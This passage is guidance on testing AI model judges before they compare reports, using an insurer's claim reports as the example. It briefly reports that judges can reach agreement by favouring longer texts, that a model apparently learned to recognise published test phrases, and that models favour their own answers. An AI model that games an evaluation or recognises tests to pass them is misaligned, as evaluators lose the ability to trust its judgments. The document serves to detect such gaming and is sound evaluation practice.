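Evaluators should test a model judge before it sees the real pairs. They can have it compare a good report with each of the following: the same sentences in random order, a report on a different claim, a version padded to twice the length, and a version in which a few impressive but meaningless sentences replace useful ones. The judge should also see every pair in both orders. Close agreement with a known ranking isn't enough, since a judge can achieve it just by favoring longer texts, as the experiment with legal memos showed.

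The evaluator should repeat the comparison with expert verdicts for each new generation of models, using the new models' own output, because a judge that agreed with handlers about last year's clumsy reports may disagree with them about this year's more fluent ones. The test material also has to be new, because a judge that has learned to recognise the old material could pass the test without its preferences having changed. After Heilig published an earlier experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that OpenAI had taught it to recognise them.

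Finally, the judge should come from a different model family than the models being compared, because there is evidence that models favour their own answers. This reduces the bias but doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, the two families' trained models largely agreed on which stories were familiar, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.80, because all chatbots share much of their style. The insurer could use judges from two outside families and send the pairs they disagree on to a claims handler. A random sample of the pairs they agree on should go to the handler too, since both judges may be wrong in the same way. The evaluator then weights the handler's verdicts to account for how often each kind of pair was sampled, so that the disputed pairs don't dominate the win rate.
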